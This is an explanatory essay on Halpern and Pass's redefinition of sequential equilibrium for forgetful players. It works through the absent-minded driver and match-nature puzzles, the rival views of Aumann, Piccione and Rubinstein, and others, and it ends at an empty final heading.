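# Halpern and Pass's sequential equilibrium for absent-minded and forgetful players

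## Why does a forgetful player seem to have reason to abandon her own best plan?

Sequential equilibrium is a standard of rational play for games that unfold over time. The economists Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced it in *Sequential Equilibria*. It requires every decision a player might face to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, but it covers only players who never forget what they saw or did. Most people, halfway through a game of bridge, cannot recall all of the bidding. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pass (2016) therefore proposed a version for players who forget, which they revised in a journal article with the same title (2022).

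Halpern and Pass could not simply reuse the old definition of sequential equilibrium because of two small puzzles in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). In each puzzle, a player works out the best plan in advance and then, partway through, appears to have good reason to drop it.

### Games, memory and equilibrium

Game theorists draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. At each branching point, a player or chance determines the next action, and each end point gives every player a payoff. An information set is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart, so she has to follow the same rule at all of them. A strategy gives a rule for each of her information sets, including those she does not expect to reach. In a behavioural strategy, the rule gives the probability of each available action, and the player makes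 a new random draw every time she reaches the information set.

A player has perfect recall if, for each of her information sets, every point in the set follows the same sequence of her own earlier information sets and actions. Otherwise she has imperfect recall, and at some point she no longer knows something she once knew or did. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives compact definitions of both, and of a more drastic form of forgetting called absentmindedness, where one path through the game passes through the same information set more than once. An absentminded player cannot tell whether she has been at her current information set before. She need not have a bad memory in the ordinary sense. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who has a perfect mental picture of every intersection so far but still fails to work out that this one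 is the seventeenth.

The most familiar test of rational play is Nash equilibrium. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only her own. In a one-player game, as Berker and colleagues note, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal strategy.

A well-known weakness of Nash equilibrium is that it puts no check on what players plan to do at points they never reach. Suppose one player threatens to answer a certain move in a way that would ruin both of them. If the other player believes the threat and avoids the move, the threat never has to be carried out, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But the threat isn't credible, because nobody would carry it out if the move were actually made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a game with the same flaw. In one of the game's Nash equilibria, a player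 plans to accept 4 at a late point in the tree where she could have 5. This plan doesn't lower her payoff, because her own opening move guarantees that play never gets there.

Kreps and Wilson dealt with this by also testing the points that play never reaches. At every information set, the player must hold some belief about how the game got there, and her strategy from there on must be a best response given that belief.

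Piccione and Rubinstein cite a standard result that, in one-player problems with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal ex ante (judged before play begins) exactly when the player never finds a reason to change it at any information set she reaches. In the two puzzles, the player's ex ante judgment of her plan differs from her interim judgment, made during play.

### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Both exits therefore belong to a single information set, which he reaches twice if he drives past the first exit.

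Suppose first that he cannot randomise, so he has only two strategies. "Always exit" takes him off at the first intersection, for a payoff of 0, and "always continue" takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. He can't get home, because that requires different actions at the two intersections and he has to act the same way at both. So he plans to continue.

Now he reaches an intersection. His plan takes him through both, so he thinks it equally likely that this is the first or the second. Exiting now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing to the motel is worth 1, so he wants to exit. Yet he foresaw everything that has happened when he was in the bar, and his preferences have not changed. If he then reflects that he would have exited at the first intersection too, this reasoning undermines itself, because he must now be at the first intersection, where he ought to continue.

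The game theorists Aumann, Hart and Perry described the version without randomising as not particularly interesting. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein maintain that the paradox appears "in full strength" in this version. They argue that rationality always concerns choice from a given set of options, and that nothing in the idea of rationality requires the set to include a randomising device.

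Randomising does help the driver, though. Let p be the probability that he exits whenever he meets an intersection. He gets home with probability (1 − p)p and reaches the motel with probability (1 − p)², so ex ante the rule is worth

4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 1.25, which is better than the motel. The expected payoff is highest where 2 − 6p = 0, so his best plan is p = 1/3, which gives 4/3. Randomising beats both of the plain strategies only because he is absentminded. Rubinstein explains in the book chapter *Modeling Limited Memory* that without absentmindedness, the expected payoff is linear in the probability of each action, so some plan without randomising always does at least as well.

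The puzzle survives the improvement. The driver sets out with the 1/3 rule, reaches an intersection, and considers switching to some other exit probability p from here on. Let a be his probability that this is the first intersection. If it is, the new rule governs the whole trip and is worth 1 + 2p − 3p². If it is the second, exiting gives 4 and continuing gives 1, so the rule is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Weighting the two cases by a and 1 − a gives

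a(1 + 2p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(1 + 3p) = 1 + (3 − a)p − 3ap².

This is greatest at p = (3 − a)/6a, or at p = 1 when that fraction exceeds 1. It equals 1/3 only if a = 1. So the driver is content with his plan only if he is certain that he has not yet passed an intersection, and it is hard to see what could justify that certainty.

Piccione and Rubinstein use long-run frequencies to set a. If the driver makes the trip on 300 nights with the 1/3 rule, he arrives at the first intersection 300 times and at the second about 200 times, since he continues two times in three. Of his about 500 arrivals, 300 are at the first intersection, so a = 3/5.

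With a = 3/5, the best p is 2/3. Switching to it appears to give an expected payoff of 1 + 2.4 × 2/3 − 1.8 × 4/9 = 1.8, compared with 1.6 for staying with 1/3. But a driver who exits with probability 2/3 at each exit has an ex ante expected payoff of only 1 + 4/3 − 4/3 = 1, the same as planning to spend the night at the motel.

If the driver is at the first intersection, switching lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1. If he is at the second, switching raises it from 2 to 3. The gain outweighs the loss because he gives the second intersection a weight of 2/5, which assumes that he followed the old rule at the first. But he was in exactly the same state of mind at the first intersection, so if the argument for switching is good now, it was equally good then, and a driver who found it convincing would have already switched.

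He might try to fix this by planning from the start to exit with probability 2/3, but his beliefs change with the plan. The value of a becomes 3/4, and he would now rather exit with probability 1/2. If he keeps adjusting, he approaches 5/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein identify as the only rule he would not want to change at an intersection. Ex ante it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so it is not the best plan, and he would want to change the best plan once he reached an intersection.

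The driver still wants to change his plan under an alternative to frequency beliefs that Piccione and Rubinstein consider. On this alternative, he takes the probability of each complete trip and divides it equally among the intersections on that trip. Under the 1/3 rule this gives a = 2/3, and he then prefers to exit with probability 7/12. The alternative also exposes a player to a losing series of bets. Suppose a fair coin sends her to one decision point on heads and to two in a row on tails, and she cannot tell any of the three apart. By equal division, she thinks heads has probability 1/2 wherever she is. At each point someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails, and she accepts. On tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents a game on average. With frequency beliefs she would put heads at 1/3 and refuse. This looks like a decent reason to prefer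 frequencies, though Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view about which beliefs are right.

### The match-nature game

The other puzzle needs no absentmindedness. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the player sees which. She may stop at once and collect 2, or continue. If she continues, she forgets what chance did and must then choose L or R. She does best to match the forgotten move:

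| | Stop | Continue, then L | Continue, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance moved left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Chance moved right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The two points at which she chooses between L and R form one information set, so her plan has to make the same choice at both. Her best plan, which Halpern and Pass call b, is to stop after left, but continue after right and play R. It is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. The main alternative, b′, is to continue after left and play L, but stop after right. It is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5. Always stopping gives 2, and always continuing gives at most 0.5, because either choice is badly wrong at one of the two points.

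Suppose she adopts b and chance moves left. If she keeps to the plan, she stops and gets 2. If she switches to b′, she continues, plays L and gets 3. So b′ now looks better, although it was the worse plan beforehand. If she had started with b′ instead, she would want to switch to b after a move to the right, because b would give her 4. Whatever strategy she picks, she will not find it optimal in both situations.

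If she could follow b after right and b′ after left, she would average 3.5, more than any strategy allows. But then she would be playing R at one point and L at another, even though she supposedly can't tell them apart. Halpern and Pass conclude that under the old definition, applied unchanged, this game has no sequential equilibrium, and neither does the driver's game if a is less than 1.

### Two principles in conflict

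Piccione and Rubinstein trace the driver's problem to a conflict between two principles that both sound sensible. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless her information or preferences change. The driver knew for certain that he would reach an intersection, so reaching one is no reason to reconsider. The second is that a person should always maximise her expected payoff given her current beliefs, which implies that the driver should switch plans.

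The match-nature player's position is slightly different because she learns which way chance moved, but her plan already provided for that. She wants to revise her later choice between L and R at a moment when she cares about only one of chance's moves, even though that choice has to be the same for both.

Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the standard model of a game leaves out too much to settle which principle should give way. In their reply to critics, they point out that it doesn't specify whether a player can decide when to decide, whether there is a planning stage or she makes each decision only when she acts, whether she can change her strategy midway and, if so, change it again, or whether she can use random devices. None of this affects the analysis when players have perfect recall, which may be why game theorists had seldom needed to specify it.

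Rubinstein notes in *Modeling Limited Memory* that the model also does not specify whether a player can remember her strategy, or remember having changed it. In the match-nature game, if she switches after left, continues, and then forgets that she switched, she falls back on plan b, plays R and gets −6. If she remembers the switch, she can infer that chance moved left, which is what she was supposed to forget.

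Piccione and Rubinstein's reply uses a military example to show that either assumption can be reasonable. An officer in the field sees the enemy, but an artillery officer behind the lines does not. The field officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position but still able to send a one-word order to fire. The match-nature player's switch makes sense if such orders get through and is unrealistic if nothing does, yet the same game tree represents both situations.

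Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they do not firmly resolve the paradox. Halpern and Pass reject switching plans in both games. Other theorists defend the driver's plan by assuming limits on how much of his behaviour he can control from any one intersection.

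## How do Halpern and Pass redefine sequential equilibrium?

In Halpern and Pass's definition, each player chooses a strategy before the game starts, like the driver in the bar, and then keeps to it. The strategy must still be a best response at every information set. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) contrast this ex ante notion with an interim one, in which a player can change her strategy at each information set. The two notions agree when players have perfect recall but differ when players forget. To make the ex ante notion work for forgetful players, Halpern and Pass changed the definitions of a belief and a switch of strategy.

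### Beliefs about reaching a point

For Kreps and Wilson, a player's belief at an information set gives the probability that she is at each of its points, so the probabilities add up to 1. Halpern and Pass instead use the probability that play reaches the point at some time, given that it reaches the information set. A driver who follows the 1/3 rule always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so his beliefs are 1 and 2/3. These can add up to more than 1, in this case 5/3, because one trip can reach both intersections.

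Only the probabilities on an information set's upper frontier have to add up to 1. The upper frontier consists of the decision points that no other point in the set precedes. Play that enters the set always enters it at exactly one of these points. The driver's upper frontier contains only the first intersection. Without absentmindedness, every point in an information set is on its upper frontier, so the requirement is the same as Kreps and Wilson's.

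To evaluate a strategy at an information set, the player calculates its expected payoff from each frontier point to the end of the game and weights the results by her beliefs. The driver puts all the weight on the first intersection. When he is at an intersection, exiting with probability p therefore has an expected payoff of 1 + 2p − 3p². This is the formula he used in the bar, so p = 1/3 is still best. Switching to 2/3, which looked attractive under frequency beliefs, now lowers his expected payoff, just as it would have in the bar. The 5/9 rule fails too, because he would rather switch to 1/3.

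If the players' strategies never lead to some information set, the probabilities conditional on reaching it are undefined. Halpern and Pass deal with this much as Kreps and Wilson did. They suppose that every player takes every available action with at least a small probability, work out the beliefs, and let the small probabilities shrink to zero. Beliefs that arise in this way are consistent with the strategies.

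### Does the driver have to think he is at the first exit?

Halpern had already used the upper frontier in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997). There, a player who reviews her strategy at an information set believes that this is her first visit. For the driver, a is then 1, the only value at which he does not want to change his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein found this assumption hard to make sense of. They suggested that the driver might reason that he would have changed his plan at the first opportunity, so if he wants to change it now, he must be at the first intersection. But then he should also be able to learn something from not wanting to change it. It is unclear why he should rule out being at the second intersection when he reviews the plan and confirms it.

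The newer definition doesn't need the belief that they attacked. The driver can think there is a 2/5 chance that he is at the second intersection and still agree that every trip through the information set starts at the first. He compares rules for whole trips, so he doesn't have to infer where he is. The definition therefore gives a coherent account of what to choose in the bar.

It helps less when a driver reconsiders on the road, because he may already have passed the first exit and wants to know what to do from here. Halpern and Pass argue that if being at an information set is what makes a player reconsider, he will do so on every visit or on none, so his first review always happens on the upper frontier. But a driver who reviews on every visit will also review at the second intersection, and Piccione and Rubinstein can ask about that review too. Halpern and Pass therefore answer the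 objection for planning, but only partly for reconsideration.

### Which switches count

Suppose a player considers switching strategies at information set X. Halpern and Pass let the switch take effect at X and at any information set that comes after X, and she keeps her old strategy everywhere else. An information set comes after X only if every point in it comes after some point in X. This guarantees that she never follows different rules at two points she can't tell apart.

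In the match-nature game, a player following plan b (stop after left, continue after right and play R) would like to switch to b′ (continue after left and play L, stop after right) if she sees chance move left. But the information set where she chooses between L and R has one point that follows left and one that follows right, so it does not come after left in the required sense. She can switch from stopping to continuing, but she would still play R, so she stops because continuing would give her −6 instead of 2.

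Halpern and Pass justify the restriction from the ex ante point of view. Changing R to L would help after left but hurt after right, and a player choosing a plan in advance cares about both. They also prove that if adopting the new strategy at every point from X onwards gives a legal strategy, their definition gives the same strategy, so the restriction excludes no legal version of an immediate switch.

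A looser ordering, on which one information set comes after another if at least one of its points does, would not work because two information sets could then each come before the other. Halpern and Pass give a game in their 2016 paper where this happens.

### Testing one information set at a time

Halpern and Pass first define a preliminary notion, sequential′ (read "sequential-prime") equilibrium. The beliefs must be consistent with the strategies, and no player may be able to gain by a permitted switch at any single information set. Both b and the driver's 1/3 rule pass this test. Unfortunately, so does b′:

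| Where the player is | Payoff from keeping to b′ | Payoff from the other action |
|---|---|---|
| After left | 3 (continue, then L) | 2 (stop) |
| After right | 2 (stop) | −2 (continue, then L) |
| Choosing between L and R | 3 (L) | −6 (R) |

In the last row, she is sure that chance moved left, because under b′ she continues only after left. She has no reason to change her choice at any of the three information sets, yet b′ is not even a Nash equilibrium, because its expected payoff is 2.5 and that of b is 3.

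b′ passes the test because she has no single information set from which she can change the whole plan. Suppose the game began with a dummy move, at which she had only one action. All her other information sets would come after it, so she could switch from b′ to b there, and b′ would fail the test. In general, if every player has an information set that comes before all her others, every sequential′ equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. But it would be odd for a move that offers no choice to determine whether b′ passes.

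### Testing groups of information sets

The final definition also tests groups of information sets. The player considers the event that play reaches at least one set in the group. Her beliefs must add up to 1 on the upper frontier of the whole group. A switch takes effect at every information set whose points all come at or after some point in the group.

One group contains the point after left and the point after right. Both points where she chooses between L and R come after this group, so she can now change that choice along with the other two. She can therefore switch from b′ to the better plan, b, which rules out b′. Plan b passes the test for every group.

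Halpern and Pass call a pair of strategies and beliefs a sequential equilibrium if the beliefs are consistent and no player would benefit from a permitted switch at any group of her information sets. One group contains all of her information sets, and there she can switch to any strategy. So every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and in a one-player game it must be planning-optimal, i.e. best when the player chooses the whole strategy before play. The absent-minded driver has only one information set, and his only planning-optimal rule is to exit with probability 1/3, so that rule is his only sequential equilibrium.

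### Randomising before and during play

Halpern and Pass let players use behavioural strategy mixtures. A player randomly chooses a behavioural strategy before the game, remembers which one she chose, and follows it throughout. In games of perfect recall, randomising either before the game or during it is enough, but forgetful players can need both.

Randomising only beforehand is not enough for the driver, because if he tosses a coin in the bar between "always exit" and "always continue", he will end up in the dangerous area or at the motel, never at home. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) cites the same limitation as a reason its own solution concepts fail in games with absentmindedness.

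Randomising only during play can fail as well. Hillas and Kvasov's 2018 working paper, *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, gives a two-player zero-sum game in which one player may have to choose between In and Out, and may have to choose between S and D. When she chooses between S and D, she can't tell whether she has already chosen between In and Out. In the only equilibrium, she plans In with S a quarter of the time and Out with D three quarters of the time. She has to decide on the pair in advance, because a behavioural strategy makes a separate draw at each information set and would sometimes combine In with D or Out with S.

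Although there are infinitely many behavioural strategies, Halpern and Pass use a result by Alpern (1988) to show that a player never has to mix over more than a certain finite number of them, which depends on the game. This matters because mixing over infinitely many seems a lot to ask of players with poor memories.

### What changed after 2016

In the 2016 paper, players had beliefs only about the points in their information sets. Conversations with John Hillas convinced Halpern and Pass that these beliefs were not enough when other players use mixtures, so the journal version adds beliefs about which strategies the others are following.

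They illustrate the problem with a game where player 1 moves left or right, player 2 moves without seeing which, and player 1 then moves again. Before the game, player 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to go left both times or right both times. Player 2 should assign probability 1/2 to each of the two points where she might be, but she should also be certain that player 1 will repeat the first move. Her best move can depend on that certainty, which the probabilities of the two points don't capture.

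In the journal version, a player also takes account of which behavioural strategy she drew, and each strategy she might draw has to pass the test separately. The 2016 version applied the test to the mixture as a whole. This change makes no difference for the driver or the match-nature player, who have no opponents and whose best strategies involve no random choice beforehand.

### What Halpern and Pass prove

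Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium. To prove this, Halpern and Pass start from perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. They consider versions of the game in which players must give every action at least some tiny probability, as if their hands might tremble. Each of these games has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategy mixtures, by a standard fixed-point argument. As the tiny probabilities shrink to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches a limit, and the limit is a perfect equilibrium. (This step relies on players having to mix over only a limited number of strategies.)

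Suppose that at the limit a player could gain from a permitted switch at some group of information sets. Then almost the same switch would help her in a game with sufficiently small trembles. Play reaches every group with positive probability in that game, and the switch changes nothing on paths that miss the group, so she would also gain ex ante. This is impossible because the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of that game. Every perfect equilibrium is therefore a sequential equilibrium.

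For players with perfect recall, the new definition picks out the same strategies as the standard one. If a switch at a group of information sets helps a player, it must help at one or more sets in the group. With perfect recall, she can make the switch at that set alone and still have a legal strategy, so testing one set at a time would also find the beneficial switch. This argument fails in the match-nature game. Switching from b′ to b helps after right, but she can't make the whole switch there, because it also changes what she would do at a point that follows left.

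Under the standard definition, with perfect recall, it is enough to check changes to one action at a time, which game theorists call the one-step deviation principle. With imperfect recall, this is no longer enough. Changing any one of the three choices in b′ lowers its expected payoff from 2.5 to 2, 0.5 or −2, but changing all three gives b and raises it to 3. Hillas and Kvasov give a simpler example. A player chooses U or D, forgets which, and then chooses L or R. She gets 4 for U and L, 1 for D and R, and 0 otherwise. If she plans D and R, changing either choice alone lowers her payoff by 1, but changing both raises it by 3.

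### Does a player who has left her plan expect to return to it?

In a one-player game, the definition can be stricter than planning-optimality only at points that the player's plan doesn't reach. At any point reached with positive probability, a permitted switch that gave the player a gain would also be a gain when evaluated at the start of the game, and a planning-optimal strategy leaves no such gains.

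Halpern and Pass give an example where the extra demand matters. A player first chooses between L, which ends the game with a payoff of 2, and R. After R, she chooses between r, which ends the game with a payoff of 1, and ℓ, which leads to a third decision point that she can't tell apart from the first. There, L gives 0 and R gives 1.5. Any plan with L is worth 2, the most she can get, so "L and ℓ" and "L and r" are both planning-optimal. They differ only in the choice between ℓ and r, which she never faces if she follows her plan.

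Halpern and Pass assume that if she finds herself at that choice, she has made a mistake and will go back to her plan. If she picks ℓ, she will play L at the next point and get 0, so she should pick r and get 1. Therefore, only "L and r" is a sequential equilibrium.

Hillas and Kvasov, who were developing a similar definition at the same time, reach the opposite conclusion in an unpublished 2020 manuscript, as Halpern and Pass understand it. They reason that the player must have played R to reach this choice, so she expects to play R again at the next point, which she can't tell apart from the first. Then ℓ is worth 1.5, more than r, so "L and ℓ" is a sequential equilibrium and "L and r" isn't.

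The main question is whether the first R was a slip or a sign of how she behaves at that information set. Halpern and Pass's answer fits naturally with their assumption that she remembers her strategy and with the idea that trembles are independent mistakes. Its drawback is that she gets only 1 from the middle point, where playing ℓ and then R would give her 1.5. This happens because a switch there can't change her rule at an information set that also includes the start of the game. Hillas and Kvasov's 2018 draft seems to allow both answers, since it lets a player's beliefs settle on a strategy that would not have taken her to where she is.

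Halpern and Pass say that the two definitions are equivalent in games without absentmindedness. The difference between them doesn't affect the driver either, because he reaches his only information set whatever he plans.

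## What may the driver change once he is on the road?

Under Halpern and Pass's definition, the driver chooses the 1/3 rule in the bar and keeps to it. But the puzzle arises at an intersection, where he wonders whether to depart from it. The answer depends on whether he can change only what he does at this intersection, or also what he will do if he meets another one.

### Changing only the present action

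Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the example contains no paradox. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, their argument is that a driver at one intersection controls only what he does there. He knows that the same reasoning applies at both intersections, but he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out. A plan is action-optimal if the driver cannot do better by changing only his present action.

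The 1/3 rule passes this test. The driver thinks that he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5, and he expects to follow the 1/3 rule if he comes to another:

| | If this is the first (3/5) | If this is the second (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing at the first intersection is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Exiting and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the rule. Switching to exiting with probability 2/3 looked better, at 1.8, only because it also changed what he would do at the next intersection.

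Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every planning-optimal strategy is action-optimal, although they use a different name for the test. Suppose the driver, still in the bar, considers exiting slightly more often. Each extra exit at the first intersection lowers his payoff by 2, and each extra exit at the second raises it by 3. He reaches the second only two thirds as often, so the loss and the gain cancel. If they didn't, he could improve his plan by changing how often he exits. Frequency beliefs weight the two intersections in the same ratio, so the loss and the gain also cancel on the road. If he instead divides the probability of each trip equally among its intersections, exiting has an expected payoff of 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the 1/3 rule fails the test.

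The result also requires each decision point to belong to exactly one information set. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops that assumption and constructs a planning-optimal strategy that isn't action-optimal.

The reverse does not hold even in ordinary games. In the match-nature game, b′ is action-optimal, although b is the better plan. This problem does not arise for the driver, because 1/3 is his only action-optimal rule.

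If he can't randomise, however, he has no action-optimal plan. If he plans always to continue, he prefers to exit, as before, and if he plans always to exit, he prefers to continue just this once, because that would get him home. So action-optimality does not help with the version in which Piccione and Rubinstein find the paradox strongest.

The 1/3 rule is worth 4/3 in the bar but 1.6 at an intersection, which may also seem odd because the driver was certain to reach one. Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) explains a similar change with a passenger who makes no driving decisions. At each of two intersections that the passenger can't tell apart, the car exits with probability 1/2. A $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip, the chance of winning is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, the passenger puts the chance at 1/3, so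 a ticket gains $3.33 on average.

Both valuations are correct. A passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection holds two tickets on every trip that reaches the second intersection, including every winning trip, and gains $5 per trip on average. So the driver's higher valuation on the road doesn't show that he has made a mistake.

### Changing the next choice too

Piccione and Rubinstein consider Aumann and colleagues' assumption plausible, but not the only reasonable one. Aumann and colleagues had dismissed control over the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask what equally mysterious process convinces the driver that a change now is a one-off. They suggest that his present choice may be evidence of what he will do at the next intersection, since he will face identical circumstances there. Aumann and colleagues could answer that two choices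 can be alike without one controlling the other. This answer is good if the driver is choosing a single action, but weaker if he is adopting a new rule.

Itzhak Gilboa went further than Aumann and colleagues and replaced the driver with two agents. Chance decides which of them acts at the first intersection, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both agents must use the same rule, the only equilibrium is to exit with probability 1/3. But the game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which no strategy in the original problem can achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anybody would think about the drive this way.

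Pierpaolo Battigalli proposed a compromise in which a player who reconsiders can change her present action and her actions at later information sets that her old plan would not have reached. Every planning-optimal strategy also passes this test. In the match-nature game, a player who follows b and sees chance move left can't change her later choice between L and R, because b reaches that information set when chance moves right.

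Barton Lipman described the opposite assumption to Aumann and colleagues', that whatever rule the driver picks now will also govern any later intersection. He then needs a rule that is still best given the beliefs it produces. If he exits with probability p, he gets to the second intersection with probability 1 − p, so his probability of being at the first is a = 1/(2 − p). His best rule given a is (3 − a)/6a, as before. Substituting for a gives

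(3 − a)/6a = (5 − 3p)/6.

This equals p only when p = 5/9. (Piccione and Rubinstein's reply once gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but that is a slip.)

When the driver considers a new rule, he assumes that he will follow it at the next intersection but did not follow it at the previous one. This is why the 5/9 rule is stable even though it is worse ex ante than the 1/3 rule.

Piccione and Rubinstein use a thought experiment to argue that the 5/9 rule is of interest. At each intersection, a computer program works out the rational exit probability for the driver. He can type Y to follow it, or N to replace the program with one that automatically uses some other probability from then on. If the program recommends 1/3, the alternative is 2/3, and he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection, then typing N has the higher expected payoff, even though it seems that a rational driver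 should always type Y. Only a recommendation of 5/9 makes Y the best answer whatever the alternative. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that it is easy to find other tests that the 5/9 rule fails.

### Making the review part of the game

The program gives the driver a definite way to control his later behaviour. Halpern and Pass do something similar in their reconsideration game. At each intersection, the driver has a small probability e of getting to review his strategy, with at most one review per trip. During a review he can adopt a new rule, which he remembers for the rest of the trip. Because he knows whether he has had a review, he needs two exit probabilities, one for ordinary driving and one for use after a review, and he chooses both in the bar.

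Suppose e is 1/100 and he makes 30,000 trips with an ordinary rule close to 1/3. He gets about 300 reviews at the first intersection and about 200 at the second. If he switches to 2/3 after each review, he loses 1/3 per review at the first intersection, 100 in total, and gains 1 per review at the second, 200 in total. This is a net gain of 100, so the switch is a good idea even when judged from the bar.

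In the original game, the driver would already have switched at the first intersection. In the reconsideration game, a driver who gets a review at the second intersection did not have one at the first, so he followed his ordinary rule at the first.

Halpern and Pass can therefore apply their definition unchanged. A review can start at either intersection, so the upper frontier of the information set for reviews includes both. As e goes to 0, the driver's beliefs on this frontier approach 3/5 and 2/5, the frequency beliefs that Piccione and Rubinstein gave him. In his best plan, the probability of exiting approaches 1/3 in ordinary driving and 2/3 after a review. When e is 1/100, these probabilities are about 0.328 and 0.666. The first is slightly below 1/3, which offsets the extra exits after reviews.

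Halpern and Pass see nothing inconsistent in this. The driver uses different rules in different situations, and he planned both of them in advance.

They stress that the result depends on assuming that reviews are equally likely at every point, that they happen only once, and that the driver remembers his new strategy. If reviews were rare but twice as likely at the second intersection as at the first, for example, he should always exit after a review. If he had a review at the first intersection on every trip, his new rule would always cover the whole trip, and the best rule would again be 1/3.

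Halpern and Pass also use the reconsideration game to define an interim equilibrium in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense. The player must act the same way with and without a review, and her strategy must be the limit of ex ante sequential equilibria as e goes to 0. Neither puzzle has such an equilibrium. The driver's two exit probabilities approach different limits, and even the 5/9 rule fails because his ordinary rule has to approach 1/3.

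In the match-nature game, a player who sees chance move left stops if she has no review, but if she has one, she continues and plays L because she will remember the switch. The review therefore splits a single information set of the original game.

### What if the driver forgets the switch?

Halpern and Pass also consider a reconsideration game in which the player changes only her present action and then forgets having done so. If the driver continues after a review at the first intersection, he follows his ordinary rule at the second. As reviews become rare, he faces the choice in the table above, where exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6. This is how Aumann and colleagues view the problem, so they disagree with Piccione and Rubinstein partly about whether a change of mind at one intersection still applies at the next.

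In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the action-stage view to games with several players and to information sets that play doesn't reach. In their multiselves sequential equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her action on a single visit to an information set. They prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium. The proof generalises Gilboa's idea by assigning a separate agent to each possible visit to an information set. No agent acts twice, so the new game has perfect recall.

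One of their examples shows how this approach can leave a player worse off. A driver, who again can't tell the two exits apart, is fleeing from a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second. If she takes the second exit, a camera there always catches her. She escapes if she takes the first exit while he waits on the highway, or if she stays on the highway while he waits at the first exit.

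If she randomises at each intersection, she will sometimes take the second exit, so she would do better to always exit or always continue. But if the policeman can predict which, he will catch her. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. It does have a multiselves equilibrium, in which she exits with probability about 0.38 at each intersection and he waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45.

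In this equilibrium, she escapes only 38% of the time. If she changed her whole plan and always exited, she would escape 55% of the time, but the test covers only changes to one action. Halpern and Pass allow behavioural strategy mixtures, so she can toss a coin before the trip to choose between always exiting and always continuing. She then escapes half the time, whatever the policeman does.

Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria suit some situations better than others. They place their approach at one extreme, where a player can predict but not control her later choices, and full advance planning at the other.

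Halpern and Pass say that Lambert and colleagues' equilibria are exactly the limits of ex ante sequential equilibria in the game with forgotten switches. This looks too strong. In the match-nature game, b′ is a multiselves equilibrium with an expected payoff of 2.5. Every ex ante sequential equilibrium of a one-player game is planning-optimal, so its expected payoff here must approach 3 as reviews become rare, and b′ cannot be a limit of such equilibria.

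### Does this resolve the paradox or replace the game?

Halpern and Pass say that allowing reconsideration creates a different, though related, game. The difference is larger than it may appear. Suppose a driver who can't randomise continues in ordinary driving and exits after a review. Because the chance of a review makes his exits random, his expected payoff is 1 + 2e − 3e², the same as if he exited with probability e at every intersection. If e were 1/3, he would average 4/3, whereas without randomising he could get at most 1 in the original game.

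The reconsideration game shows when the argument for switching is sound, though not what the driver should do in the original game. The argument holds only if he rarely reconsiders and the new rule lasts. If he reconsiders at every intersection, it fails, and 1/3 is best. This seems to answer the most puzzling part of the paradox, that the argument appeared to apply to every driver at every intersection.

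Piccione and Rubinstein would probably not count this as a full resolution. In their reply to critics, they said it was no surprise that the paradox disappears once someone adds specific assumptions, and that the experts' assumptions differed widely. But they also argued that the standard model leaves reconsideration unspecified. If so, any answer has to add assumptions about it, and the reconsideration game at least makes them explicit.

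One can also accept the driver's change of mind but say that he has learned something. If the trip is divided into two periods, he may already be on the dangerous road in the second, and seeing an intersection rules this out. If he starts by treating the two periods of each possible trip as equally likely and then updates in the usual way, his best exit probability at an intersection is about 0.47. His plan in the bar is still to exit with probability 1/3, but the new evidence explains the difference. This approach has two weaknesses. He knew in the bar that he would see an intersection, and he averages only about 1.28 per trip if he exits with probability 0.47.

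### Choosing to forget

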